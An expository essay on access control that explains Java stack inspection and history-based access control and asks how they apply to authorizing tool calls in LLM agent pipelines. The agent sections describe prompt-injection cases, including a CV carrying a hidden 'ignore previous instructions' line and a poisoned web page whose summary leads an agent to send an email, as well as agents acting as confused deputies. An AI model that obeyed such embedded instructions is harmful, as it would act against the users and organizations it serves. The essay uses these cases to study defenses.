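# Whether stack inspection and history-based access control carry over to LLM agent pipelines

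## Why does it matter who is behind a request?

Stack inspection and history-based access control are two methods for deciding whether a running program may do something sensitive, such as deleting a file or opening a network connection. Stack inspection bases the decision on all the code that is waiting for the operation to finish, not only the code that requested it. Java's vendors adopted this method in the late 1990s, and Microsoft later used it in .NET. History-based access control, proposed in 2003, also takes into account code that has already finished.

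The problem behind both methods recurs in AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. An agent may try to delete a file because its user wanted it deleted, because another agent passed the job along, or because a web page contained an instruction to delete it. The software that must allow or block the deletion often has only the agent's identity to base that decision on.

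### Permissions and the immediate caller

Abadi and Fournet's *Access Control based on Execution History* describes the standard model of access control as a matrix that lists who may perform which operations on which objects. For example, a payroll clerk may read the salary file, and a payroll manager may also change it. Each entry is a permission. The "who" is a principal, which Wallach and Felten's *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (1998) defines as a person, organization or other entity that may have the right to take or authorize actions. Programs often count as principals too.

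The software that applies the matrix is called the enforcement point, or the reference monitor in older papers. *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) gives the usual requirements for it: every request passes through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is simple enough to verify. A valid login establishes who sent a request (authentication), but the enforcement point must then decide whether that principal may have what it requested (authorization).

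The matrix does not specify whose row to look up when one program acts for somebody else. The simplest rule is to use the permissions of the immediate caller, the program that makes the request. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the standard account of how that rule fails.

The events took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX and also recorded which language features people used in a file there, (SYSX)STAT. So that it could write to this file, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL. One customer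 learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had the license, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. A program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party can misuse is called a confused deputy.

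Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but that directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. Refusing (SYSX)BILL by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when the staff granted the license, because the compiler then ran with authority "stemming from two sources", the customer and the license, and a request to open a file did not show which one applied.

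Tymshare then added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file, which would have protected the billing records. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's answer was to replace the scheme with capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file would have had none to pass to the compiler. Java's vendors also considered capabilities, but they all adopted an approach that kept the lists of permissions and checked callers further back than the immediate one.

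### The call stack, and why Java needed it

Looking further back was possible because a running program already keeps a record of who called whom. When one procedure calls another, it waits for the result, and the runtime (the software that executes the program) stores a record of each unfinished call. That record is a stack frame, and the frames together form the call stack. Suppose a game downloaded from a website saves a high score:

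| Position | Procedure now running or waiting | Where the code came from |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | `openFile` | System library |
| Middle | `saveScore` | System library |
| Oldest | `playGame` | Downloaded from a website |

The immediate caller of `openFile` is `saveScore`, which is trusted library code. Only the oldest frame shows that the request began with a stranger's program. Each frame disappears when its function returns, so once `openFile` and then `saveScore` have finished, the stack holds no record of either call.

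Operating systems normally keep programs apart by running each in its own process, with hardware preventing one from reaching into another's memory. Java's early use in web browsers ruled this out. A page could contain an applet, a small program that the browser downloaded and ran in the same process as its own trusted code. Wallach and colleagues give two reasons for sharing a process. First, a browser had to run on many operating systems, and not all of them exposed the necessary hardware protection. Second, calls between processes were slow. In their measurements, such a call took 230 microseconds, against 0.2 for a call within one process, and two sets of Java test programs crossed between trusted and untrusted code roughly 30,000 times per second of processor time. They estimated that a process boundary at each crossing would have made the programs run seven to nine times slower. They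 acknowledge mixing figures from different machines, but the difference in call times is about a thousandfold, which leaves plenty of room for error.

So the Java runtime had to separate local code from applets itself. Its first policy was crude. Code from the local disk could do anything, while an applet could not touch files and could contact only the machine it came from. To apply this policy, the runtime had to tell which kind of code was behind each sensitive call. It could not rely on the immediate caller. In HotJava, a browser written in Java, the browser and the applets inside it requested files through the same system libraries. The runtime had to look deeper in the stack, where each frame identified the code it was running. Stack inspection does this, starting from the most recent call. It allows an operation only if every frame it checks has permission, and it stops after checking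 a frame whose code has explicitly taken responsibility for the operation.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in software that runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads this text, called its context, and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command with these arguments". The software executes the call, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer, and a single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

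An enforcement point naturally belongs between the model's output and the execution of the call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a model's choice of a tool is a proposal, not an authorization decision. Common frameworks leave much of that decision to the developers who build on them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restrict which tools a model can reach, but none has a built-in check that examines a call's arguments and blocks the call by default before the tool takes effect. The audit covered design and ran no attacks on live services, so it shows who is responsible for authorization but not how often failures occur.

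Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and donated it to an industry consortium about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Its main software kits are now downloaded close to half a billion times a month. In the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July, a tool call includes the tool's name, its arguments and the identity of the client application that sent it, which is again the immediate caller. Information about the user, or about other agents further up, has to be sent another way, such as in an access token.

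The agent that makes a tool call often received its task from another agent. An orchestrator is an agent that breaks a task into parts and hands them out, and a sub-agent is one that receives a part. In Anthropic's Claude Research, for example, a lead agent plans a search and launches several sub-agents to carry it out in parallel, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports. Sub-agents may delegate in turn. This arrangement is an agent pipeline. The delegation lineage is the record of who handed the task to whom, from the user down to the agent that makes the tool call.

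Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that existing standards for access tokens can already record a chain of acting parties, but that recording the chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. The narrowing comes from attenuation, the rule that each handoff may reduce the authority passed on but never widen it. For example, a sub-agent asked to summarize a document should not inherit the right to edit it.

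### The deputy that reads everything

The simplest form of Hardy's problem carries over to agents almost unchanged. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database tells an agent to show all salaries. The agent has access to the database for administrative work. If the enforcement point checks only the agent's permissions, the employee gets the salaries. Checking the employee's permissions as well would prevent this.

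Each agent added to a pipeline is another deputy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the failure to a receiving agent that treats a request from upstream as sanctioned, and notes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The request can also come from outside the pipeline. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves untrusted content, summarizes it and forwards the summary to a more privileged agent.

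That last route depends on prompt injection, in which text placed in content an agent reads steers the agent as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A language model can't keep instructions and data strictly apart, as a database can, because its whole input is one run of text from which it predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw.

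Delegation lineage helps less here than it would have at Tymshare. The customer who destroyed the billing records had run the compiler, so a check that looked one step further back would have found him. Here the lineage runs from the recruiter to the agent, both entitled to approve interviews, and omits the job candidate, who caused the approval without delegating anything to anyone. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two separate graphs, one for who passed authority to whom and one for where content came from and where it may flow, and argue that an enforcement point has to consult both.

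David C also relays a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that has read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger may do. History-based access control applied much the same idea to code two decades earlier.

### The question

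The salary example suggests that an enforcement point that examines the whole delegation lineage before authorizing a tool call should repeat the main success of the older methods, which is catching a deputy whose requester lacks the permission, wherever the lineage is accurate. It is less clear which of their other successes and failures will recur. As Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, program code fixes which components can call which in conventional distributed systems, whereas an agent chooses its next step at run time, from text that mixes instructions with outside material.

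Abadi and Fournet identified three weaknesses in stack inspection that need testing against agent systems:

- **Privilege amplification.** Trusted code sometimes has to do what its callers may not. Tymshare's compiler had to write to the statistics file for customers with no right to touch it. Any rule that counts every caller therefore needs an exception by which trusted code can make its own rights count alone, and a careless use of the exception brings the confused deputy back. An agent that uses its own credentials to serve a less privileged user is in the same position.
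- **Performance cost.** Examining the whole stack at every sensitive operation can be slow, and programmers who cared more about speed than security often replaced the check with a faster, riskier one.
- **The gap between record and influence.** The stack lists the code that is still waiting, which is not the same as the code that shaped the request. Suppose a sub-agent reads a booby-trapped web page, returns a summary and finishes, and the orchestrator then sends an email that the summary prompted. The lineage of that email contains the user and the orchestrator, but neither the sub-agent nor the author of the page.

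## How did stack inspection decide?

All three weaknesses come from the details of a short algorithm. Wallach and Felten describe a simple form of it that Netscape used in Navigator 3.0. It had two principals, "system" for the Java runtime and its built-in libraries and "untrusted" for everything else, and one privilege, full access. Each stack frame had a label for its principal and room for a flag. System code, but not untrusted code, could set the flag on its own frame to signal that it was about to do something dangerous. Before any dangerous operation, the runtime searched the stack from the newest frame to the oldest. It allowed the operation if it reached a flagged frame first and refused if it reached an untrusted frame first.

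*Access Control and Stack Inspection*, from McGraw and Felten's book *Securing Java* (1999), describes an applet that calls a system procedure to open a web address. If the address points to a file in the browser's own cache, the system code sets its flag, so the search stops there and the applet gets the file. If the address points to any other file on the user's disk, the system code leaves the flag unset, so the search continues to the applet's frame and the runtime denies access.

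In this version, code is either fully trusted or untrusted. The full algorithm has many principals and a separate privilege for each kind of resource, so a game can have access to the screen but not the disk.

### Rights fixed at loading

The full algorithm uses the static rights of each piece of code, which are the most that code may do. *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2* (Gong and Schemers, 1998) explains how Sun's version assigned them. A policy, written by the user or an administrator, matched code by where it came from and who had digitally signed it, and listed the permissions for each match. One sample entry lets any code from Gong's page on Sun's website read and write files in the directory `/tmp` and connect to Sun's machines. The runtime looked up the policy when it loaded the code, then locked the resulting set of permissions against changes.

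One permission can cover another. Code that may read everything in `/tmp` may also read `/tmp/README.txt`, even if the policy never names that file.

Stack inspection depends on Java's type safety. A Java program cannot treat a number as a memory address, so it cannot alter a stack frame in the runtime's memory. It also cannot call the operating system except through the system libraries, where Java's designers put the checks.

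### Four operations and one search

Wallach and Felten describe the algorithm with four operations, using Netscape's names for them. T stands for a protected resource, such as the file system:

- **`enablePrivilege(T)`** marks the current stack frame as having the privilege for T enabled. This is how code takes responsibility for an operation.
- **`disablePrivilege(T)`** puts a mark on the current frame that hides any privilege for T enabled earlier.
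- **`revertPrivilege(T)`** removes the marks that the current frame has acquired.
- **`checkPrivilege(T)`** searches the stack. It returns normally if the search succeeds and raises an error if it fails. The library that guards T has to call it before every use of T.

The search starts at the newest frame and applies three tests to each frame, in this order:

1. If the policy forbids this frame's code to use T, refuse.
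2. If this frame has an enabled privilege for T, allow.
3. If this frame has a disabled privilege for T, refuse.

If none of the tests applies, the search moves on to the next older frame.

The policy test comes first, so a mark on a frame has no effect if the frame's code has no right to T. Netscape's `enablePrivilege` also checked the policy and failed if the caller lacked that right. Wallach and Felten consider this extra check unnecessary in their model and relate it to Netscape's user interface.

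Wallach and colleagues describe two problems with a simpler design, in which code enables a privilege and later disables it. First, a Java program can run several threads, which are separate sequences of calls, each with its own stack. If an enabled privilege applied to all of them, a badly timed switch between threads could give it to untrusted code. Second, a programmer might forget to disable the privilege on one of the ways out of a procedure, which is an easy mistake when an error can end the procedure early. Marking the stack frame avoids both problems because the mark belongs to one thread and disappears with the frame when the procedure returns.

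The simpler design was also vulnerable to what is called a luring attack. Trusted code often calls untrusted code, for example when a graphics library notifies an applet of an event on the screen. If the library had enabled a privilege beforehand, the applet could have used it. The newest-first search prevents this because it reaches the applet's frame before the library's mark.

### When the search runs out of frames

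Sometimes the search passes every frame without meeting any of the three conditions. Netscape then refused access, while Sun and Microsoft allowed it.

Applets without the necessary right were denied access under either rule, because the search had already stopped at their frames. The rules differed for trusted programs, such as a local application that had every right it needed but tried to delete a file without enabling any privilege. Sun and Microsoft allowed the deletion, while Netscape refused it until the programmer added a call to `enablePrivilege`.

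Wallach and colleagues see merit in both choices. Netscape's choice follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the rights it currently needs. Microsoft's requires less work from developers and lets existing trusted applications run unmodified. According to *Securing Java*, Netscape could be strict because it supported only code in its browser, not standalone Java applications.

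The vendors also differed over new threads. A new thread starts with a new stack, which by itself holds no record of the code that created the thread. Netscape gave the new stack no enabled privileges. Sun and Microsoft gave it the security state of the frame that created the thread, as in an ordinary procedure call.

Each vendor's rule for new threads fits its rule for what happens when a check reaches the bottom of the stack. Netscape's rule grants nothing to an unmarked stack, so a new thread could safely start with nothing. Under Sun's rule, a stack of only trusted frames passes every check that those frames have the rights for. An applet could therefore have escaped the check by getting trusted code to run in a new thread, unless that thread inherited the applet's limits. Gong and Schemers give much the same reason for inheritance. Without it, a child thread could gain access that its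 parent lacked, and programmers would have to take extra care whenever they created a thread.

### The same rule as an intersection

Sun's and Microsoft's version has a compact equivalent. If no frame has enabled or disabled anything, the search succeeds only when every frame's code has the right in question. The rights of the running computation, its current rights, are therefore the rights that all the frames have in common:

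current rights = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

Here S₁ is the oldest frame's set of static rights, Sₙ is the newest frame's, and ∩ means "the members that both sets share". Code cannot gain rights by calling more powerful code or by being called from it, because its own set is one of those intersected.

An enabled privilege cuts the intersection short. Suppose frame k is the newest frame to have enabled the right p. The frames older than k then stop counting for p, and the check succeeds if

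p ∈ Sₖ ∩ Sₖ₊₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

The check still includes frame k, so code can only enable rights that it has. It also includes everything that frame k calls, which is how stack inspection protects against luring.

*A Simple Semantics and Static Analysis for Java Security* (Banerjee and Naumann, 2001) defines the rule recursively. A check for a right p passes if the newest frame's code has p and either that frame has enabled p or the check passes on the rest of the stack. An empty stack fails the check, as in Netscape's rule, but passes under Sun's and Microsoft's.

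The systems differed in how many permissions one call could enable. In Sun's JDK 1.2, a single call enabled all of the code's own permissions. In .NET, as Abadi and Fournet note, code could choose individual permissions to enable. In either case, the runtime could decide without computing the intersection of the frames' permissions. Sun's implementation, for example, checked the requested permission against each frame in turn and stopped at the first frame that decided the result.

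### An applet, a library and a password file

In Abadi and Fournet's example of the rule, an applet's `Main` procedure calls `CleanUp`, a procedure in a trusted library, and passes it the name of a password file. `CleanUp` deletes whatever file it receives by calling the system procedure `File.Delete`, which checks for permission first.

To keep the sets small, suppose there are only two rights, "screen" and "delete". The applet has {screen}. The library and the system code both have {screen, delete}. The table follows the search for "delete", first when `CleanUp` has enabled nothing and then when it has enabled "delete" before calling `File.Delete`:

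| Frame, newest first | Static rights | Nothing enabled | `CleanUp` has enabled "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `File.Delete` | {screen, delete} | Has the right, no mark: continue | Has the right, no mark: continue |
| `CleanUp` | {screen, delete} | Has the right, no mark: continue | Has the right and a mark: **allow** |
| `Main` (applet) | {screen} | Lacks the right: **refuse** | Not reached |

When no privilege is enabled, the intersection of the three sets is {screen}, which does not contain "delete", so the password file is not deleted. When the privilege is enabled, stack inspection checks only the two newest frames for "delete". Both have it, so the file is deleted.

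Now suppose `CleanUp` enables "delete" and then calls a second applet procedure, which itself tries to delete the file. The applet's second frame is newer than the mark on `CleanUp`, so the search reaches that frame first and denies the request.

So `CleanUp` should not enable the privilege for a file name that a stranger supplies. But some trusted code legitimately needs the exception, as Tymshare's compiler did. Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture* describes an application that is not allowed to open font files, although the system utility that displays its documents has to read them. *Stack Inspection* (Fournet and Gordon, 2002) describes a library procedure that lets any caller read the operating system's version. The procedure enables file access, but only to read one fixed file.

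Banerjee and Naumann's example is a procedure for changing passwords. User code has the right to change a password but not the right to write to the password file, while the system's code has both. The system procedure first checks that its caller may change a password. If so, it enables the right to write to the file and calls a second procedure that does the writing. If user code calls the writing procedure directly, the check fails, even if the user code first tries to enable the right to write, because that right is not in its static set. The system procedure thus replaces a check on the caller's right to write to the file with a more suitable check on its right to change a password. The programmer has to include the password check, because the algorithm works the same way whether or not the trusted code has checked anything.

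### A check as a proof

Critics considered stack inspection ad hoc because its definition depended on details of how Java worked. Wallach and Felten responded by translating it into a logic of access control that Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin had developed for reasoning about who has authorized what.

In this logic, principals make statements. The statement Ok(T) means the runtime should allow access to T in the present situation. A principal A can also "speak for" another principal B, which means any statement by A also counts as a statement by B.

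The translation treats every stack frame as a principal and gives it a set of statements:

- When a frame enables the privilege for T, it adds Ok(T) to its set.
- When a frame F calls a procedure, the new frame receives all of F's statements, each with "F says" in front. After another call, by a frame G, a statement might read "G says F says Ok(T)".
- When a frame disables the privilege for T, it drops every statement that contains Ok(T).

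The speaks-for relation links running code to the policy. A frame speaks for the code it runs, the code speaks for whoever signed it, and a signer with a right to T speaks for T. An axiom lets T authorize access to itself. A check then amounts to looking for a proof of Ok(T) from the current frame's statements, the signatures and the policy.

In the password-file example, `File.Delete` receives the statement "`CleanUp` says Ok(delete)" if `CleanUp` has enabled the privilege. `CleanUp` has the right to delete files, so it speaks for "delete". Its statement therefore counts as a statement by "delete", which completes the proof.

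If the privilege has not been enabled, the logic represents the rule at the bottom of the stack by the statements that a program's first frame starts with. Under Sun's and Microsoft's rule, that frame starts with Ok(T) for every resource T, and under Netscape's it starts with none. With Sun's rule, `File.Delete` receives "`CleanUp` says `Main` says Ok(delete)". The applet's `Main` does not speak for "delete", so this statement does not prove Ok(delete). A chain of statements works only if every frame in it has the right, as the intersection rule requires.

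Wallach and Felten give a procedure for deciding whether such a proof exists. They prove that it always finishes and is sound, meaning it allows access only when a proof exists. They also prove that it gives the same answers as the stack search, although the written proof covers only calls, enabling and checking. They omit disabling, reverting and returning for clarity and expect the proof to extend to them easily.

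They could not prove that the procedure is complete, meaning that whenever it refuses access, no proof exists. They believed this but offered it only as a conjecture. This gap is less serious for security than the opposite one would be, because if the conjecture is false, the runtime may sometimes refuse an access that the logic would justify, but it will still never grant an unjustified one.

Soundness, however, guarantees only that code with the right to T authorized the access, not that authorizing it was wise. If an applet chooses the password file and `CleanUp` enables "delete" for it, the proof is valid even though the password file is deleted.

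### Passing the security state along

The logic also offered a way to avoid the search. Wallach and Felten noticed that neither the order of the speakers in a chain nor their repetition affects the answer, so "G says F says F says Ok(T)" can be reduced to one mention each of F and G. A system with finitely many principals and resources then has only finitely many distinct sets of statements, so the runtime can represent each set by a compact value.

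They proposed security-passing style, in which each procedure receives the security state from its caller as an extra, hidden argument, adjusts it and passes it to whatever it calls. A check only has to consult that argument.

Fournet and Gordon give a version in which the state is simply the set of current rights, D. It needs four rules, where S is the set of static rights of the code now running:

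- On entry to a procedure, D becomes D ∩ S.
- When the code enables a set of rights R, D becomes D ∪ (R ∩ S). In other words, it gains those rights in R that it is entitled to.
- On return, the caller carries on with the D it had before the call.
- A check for p succeeds if p is in D.

For the applet and the library, D develops as follows:

| Step | D, nothing enabled | D, "delete" enabled |
|---|---|---|
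| Start | {screen, delete} | {screen, delete} |
| Enter `Main` | {screen} | {screen} |
| Enter `CleanUp` | {screen} | {screen} |
| `CleanUp` enables "delete" | (does not happen) | {screen, delete} |
| Enter `File.Delete` | {screen} | {screen, delete} |
| Check "delete" | Refuse | Allow |

These answers match the search's because both methods depend on the same two kinds of event. D loses a right when a call enters code that lacks it, and regains it only when code that has the right enables it. The search goes through the same events backwards and stops at the most recent one that affects the right being checked. Fournet and Gordon prove that the two methods agree, as do Banerjee and Naumann, but each proof covers a small model language rather than all of Java.

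A program can add the extra argument that security-passing style needs by rewriting Java code as it loads, so the rewritten code runs on any Java system, even one without stack inspection. Wallach, Appel and Felten later developed the idea in full in *SAFKASI*. Security-passing style requires some bookkeeping at every call, whether or not a check follows. Sun decided against computing rights in advance because calls between differently trusted code were far more frequent than checks.

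The rule works without a stack as long as each caller passes on an accurate security state. Wallach and Felten sketched how to send that state to another machine. Agents that run as separate programs share no call stack, so a rule of this kind would require them to send the state to each other in a similar way.

### Protection for code that makes no checks

`CleanUp` contains no security code, and its programmer never considered applets. Even so, with no permissions enabled, the applet cannot use it to delete the password file. Protecting such code was the main achievement of stack inspection. Abadi and Fournet treat this protection as a basic requirement for any solution to the confused deputy problem, because nobody can expect programmers to rewrite every library function with attackers in mind.

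Under stack inspection, only two groups of programmers had to think about security. Those who guarded a resource had to call the check, and those who wanted to let less trusted callers use their rights had to enable a privilege. Everyone else could ignore the mechanism and still have some protection from untrusted callers. If they forgot something, they usually got an error message rather than a deleted file.

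Wallach and colleagues report that early versions of Java, JDK 1.0 and 1.1, hard-coded how many stack frames should lie between the low-level system code and an applet. Gong and Schemers call the older approach fragile because it left programmers to trace the callers themselves.

The mechanism also let outside developers add their own protected services. Wallach and colleagues describe a class that gives applets a scratch directory. The class enables general file access for itself, then gives the applet an object that can open files only in that directory. The class's developer needs a signature that the user trusts for file access, but not the unlimited authority of the system libraries.

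Fournet and Gordon found it surprisingly hard to state stack inspection's protection as a theorem. They proved that, under two main conditions, any dangerous operation that takes place would also have taken place with the untrusted code removed. Trusted code must discard whatever the untrusted code returns, and no code may enable a right that the untrusted code lacks. Ordinary programs routinely break both conditions, because libraries enable privileges and callers usually want the results of their calls.

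## What did the stack miss, and how did execution history fill the gap?

Suppose procedure A calls B, B returns, and A then calls C, which deletes a file. When the runtime checks permissions, only A and C are on the stack. B's frame disappeared when B returned, although B may have supplied the file name or changed memory that A relies on. As Abadi and Fournet point out, stack inspection protects a procedure from its callers but not from the procedures it calls.

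Abadi and Fournet consider it impractical to expect A to check whatever B returns. A may be a library function whose programmer never thought about security. The programmer may also not know what B is, because object-oriented programs often choose which procedure to call only at run time.

### A file name, an object and an error

In their main example, a trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes that file:

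```
string s = BadPlugIn.TempFile();
File.Delete(s);
```

The plug-in returns the path of a password file. It never tries to open or delete anything, so it triggers no check. When `File.Delete` performs its check, the stack contains only trusted code, so the check passes and the password file is deleted.

The program could have examined the string first, but a second example rules that out. Untrusted code creates an object of a trusted library class called `Task`, gives it the path of the password file, and returns the object. The trusted program then calls the object's `Start` procedure, which deletes the file. The program cannot examine the path because it is private to the object, and the program's programmer may not know that `Start` deletes anything. `Task` could check for permission when it receives the path, but its programmer would then have to know which permissions `File.Delete`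 will later require and how it interprets file names, which are details of another library.

In the third example, a trusted class stores the name of a temporary file and runs a procedure called `proceed`. If `proceed` fails with a system error, the class deletes the temporary file. An untrusted plug-in substitutes its own `proceed`, which changes the stored name to that of the password file and tries to delete that file directly. Stack inspection blocks this attempt because the plug-in's frame is still on the stack. The plug-in then raises a false out-of-memory error, which ends its procedure and removes its frame. The trusted error handler then deletes the password file.

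These are short, made-up programs, but *Beyond Stack Inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) reported the same weakness in the code of Eclipse, a programming environment. One component enabled its own privilege to read a system property, which is a named setting of the Java runtime. The property's name came, through intermediate steps, from another component that had no right to read the property and was not on the stack. The paper reports no actual attack. The developers might have decided that the second component should have the right, but a stack search gave them no reason to consider it.

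### How much stack inspection guarantees

Fournet and Gordon studied the problem in a small model language. Untrusted code has a set of static rights S, and a step is dangerous if it needs a right outside S. They proved that untrusted code running alone never takes a dangerous step. A fixed sandbox with the rights S would guarantee the same without searching the stack. The theorem described earlier, about trusted and untrusted code running together, does not cover the plug-in example, because the trusted program in that example uses an untrusted result.

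They then changed the language so that a result kept some trace of its origin. Ordinary stack inspection drops a frame as soon as the code inside it has produced a value. Fournet and Gordon considered three alternatives:

- **Frame capture.** A function returned by untrusted code keeps that code's frame, so the frame's limits apply whenever somebody calls the function.
- **Framed values.** A returned value keeps its frame as a label when the program passes it to another procedure.
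- **Full dependency tracking.** A procedure that receives a value from untrusted code runs inside the untrusted frame, whether or not it uses the value.

Full dependency tracking has the strongest guarantee. A program takes a dangerous step if and only if it would also do so with the untrusted code erased. For the other two, the theorem guarantees only that if a program does something dangerous, it would still do something dangerous with harmless code in place of the untrusted part.

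Frame capture and framed values would both stop a returned function from reading a secret file on an applet's behalf. But neither would stop the program from deleting the password file when the plug-in supplies its name, because their checks consider the rights of the running code and ignore any label on the file name. The theorem's weaker guarantee still holds, since the program would also have deleted a file if harmless code had chosen the name.

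The theorems about these variants leave out privilege amplification, and Fournet and Gordon called the variants purely theoretical. Abadi and Fournet's history-based method is roughly a practical development of one of these variants. It tracks the flow of control between pieces of code but not the flow of data.

### Rights that stay lost

The history-based method resembles security-passing style. The runtime again keeps a set D of current rights, intersects it with the static rights of each piece of code that runs, and checks permissions against it. The important difference is that when a procedure returns, the caller keeps only the rights that remain after the call, instead of getting back the D it had before.

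Code may explicitly add rights to D, but only from its own static rights. A policy can limit this further, for example by making certain rights impossible to restore.

If no code adds rights, D is the intersection of the static rights of all the code that has run. Stack inspection uses the same formula but leaves out code that has returned.

For the plug-in example, suppose again that there are only two rights, "screen" and "delete". The program and the system library have both, while the plug-in has only "screen". The table compares the current rights under the two methods:

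| Step | Stack inspection | History-based |
|---|---|---|
| `Main` starts | {screen, delete} | {screen, delete} |
| `Main` calls `TempFile` in the plug-in | {screen} | {screen} |
| `TempFile` returns the path | {screen, delete} | {screen} |
| `Main` calls `File.Delete` | {screen, delete} | {screen} |
| `File.Delete` checks for "delete" | **Allow** | **Refuse** |

The two columns first differ at the third step, when the plug-in returns. `Main` contains no security code, and its programmer did not have to suspect the plug-in.

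The other two attacks fail for the same reason. D loses "delete" when the untrusted code creates the `Task` object, so `Start` cannot delete the file. In the third example, the error handler starts with at most the plug-in's rights.

The runtime can keep D, the current rights, in an ordinary variable, usually one for each thread. A check reads this variable instead of searching the stack. A new thread starts with its parent's current rights, and when two threads join, the runtime intersects their rights. Abadi and Fournet show that each call needs only one extra intersection, which the runtime can skip when D already lies within the static rights of the code it is about to run.

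Keeping the rights in the variable D also removes a conflict with a compiler optimization. When a procedure ends by calling another, a compiler can save memory by reusing the first procedure's frame. Under stack inspection, this could let untrusted code erase its own frame just before trusted code runs a check, so most implementations forbid or restrict the optimization. It is safe under the history-based method because D already reflects the loss of rights.

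Abadi and Fournet implemented only part of the design. Their published C# code shows how to store, check and restore rights, but it omits the automatic updates that the method depends on. They took no detailed performance measurements and suspected that these would mean little until someone had built the method into the .NET runtime. They argued for its speed by comparing it with other researchers' work, which had imitated stack inspection by computing rights at each call, apparently with no more overhead than searching the stack. The history-based computation is generally simpler than that one.

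### Grant and Accept

A program that could only lose rights would soon be unable to do much, so Abadi and Fournet propose two constructs for restoring them. Each applies to a block of code B and a set of rights P, where P must lie within the static rights of the code using the construct. Let D₀ be the current rights before the construct runs and D₁ the current rights when B finishes.

**Grant(P) {B}** is for trusted code that runs after less trusted code, for instance because an applet has called it. The runtime sets D to D₀ ∪ P, runs B, and then sets D to D₀ ∩ D₁. The extra rights therefore end with the block, and any rights lost inside it stay lost. Grant does much the same job as `doPrivileged` in Java or `Assert` in .NET.

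**Accept(P) {B}** is for trusted code that calls less trusted code and continues afterwards. The runtime runs B without adding any rights. If B finishes normally, the runtime restores only the rights in P that the program had before the block. It does this by setting the current rights D to D₁ ∪ (D₀ ∩ P), where D₀ and D₁ are the rights before and after B runs. If B ends with an unhandled error, the runtime restores nothing.

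The programmer should put a check of the untrusted result inside the Accept block. In the plug-in example, `Main` could use Accept({delete}) around a block that calls `TempFile` and raises an error unless the path is in the temporary directory. If the path passes, D becomes

{screen} ∪ ({screen, delete} ∩ {delete}) = {screen, delete}

and the deletion goes ahead. If the plug-in returns the password file's path, the error ends the block and D remains {screen}.

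Accept cannot give a program rights it lacked before the block. If an applet without the right to delete files had called `Main`, D₀ would already have lacked "delete", and Accept would not have restored it.

Programmers can still misuse both constructs. The runtime does not verify that an Accept block contains a good check, or any check at all. But a caller no longer regains its rights automatically when untrusted code returns, as it does under stack inspection. Under the history-based method, a programmer has to write a line that restores them, which gives auditors a definite place to look and shows who was responsible if something goes wrong.

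### Never more than the stack would allow

Given the same static rights, the current rights under the history-based method are always a subset of those under stack inspection. Both methods start with the same set and remove the same rights when a call enters less trusted code. When the call returns, stack inspection restores the earlier set, while the history-based method leaves that set or a smaller one. Grant adds the same rights in both systems, and Accept restores at most the rights that were there before.

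Banerjee and Naumann prove the main step for a small object-oriented language in *History-based Access Control and Secure Information Flow*. They show that executing any command, including Grant and Accept, leaves the program with a subset of the rights it had before.

This makes it safer to move existing software to the new method. Old programs may run into additional refusals, but they should not gain access to anything. If the refusals are a nuisance, Accept can reproduce the old behavior. Abadi and Fournet give the example of a program that runs an applet and then a database query:

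```
Accept(current) { applet.run(); }
SQL.run();
```

Here P is the whole of D₀, so after a normal return D becomes D₁ ∪ D₀. Since D₁ is contained in D₀, the result is D₀, as under stack inspection. Placing such an Accept around every call that may lower the current rights would reproduce stack inspection throughout a program, except for calls that end in an unhandled error, but it would also bring back the A-B-C flaw. Abadi and Fournet believed that relatively few calls in existing libraries would need this treatment, but they did not count them.

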